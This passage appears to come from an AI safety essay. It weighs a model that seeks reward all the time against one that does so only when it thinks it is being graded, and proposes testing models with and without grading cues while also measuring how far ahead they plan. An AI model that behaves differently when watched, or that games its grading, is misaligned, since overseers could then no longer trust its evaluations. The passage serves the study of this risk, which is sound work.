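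Everyday experience is reasonable evidence against a model that seeks reward all the time. It is much weaker evidence against one that seeks reward only when it thinks it is being graded, since that model could be pleasant and honest with ordinary users. Researchers could try to distinguish these by giving a model the same work with and without reason to believe it will be graded. They would also need to learn how far ahead the model looks. A model that wants a high score on its current task has a goal, but it might achieve that goal within minutes and have little reason to gather resources or care what happens to it afterward.
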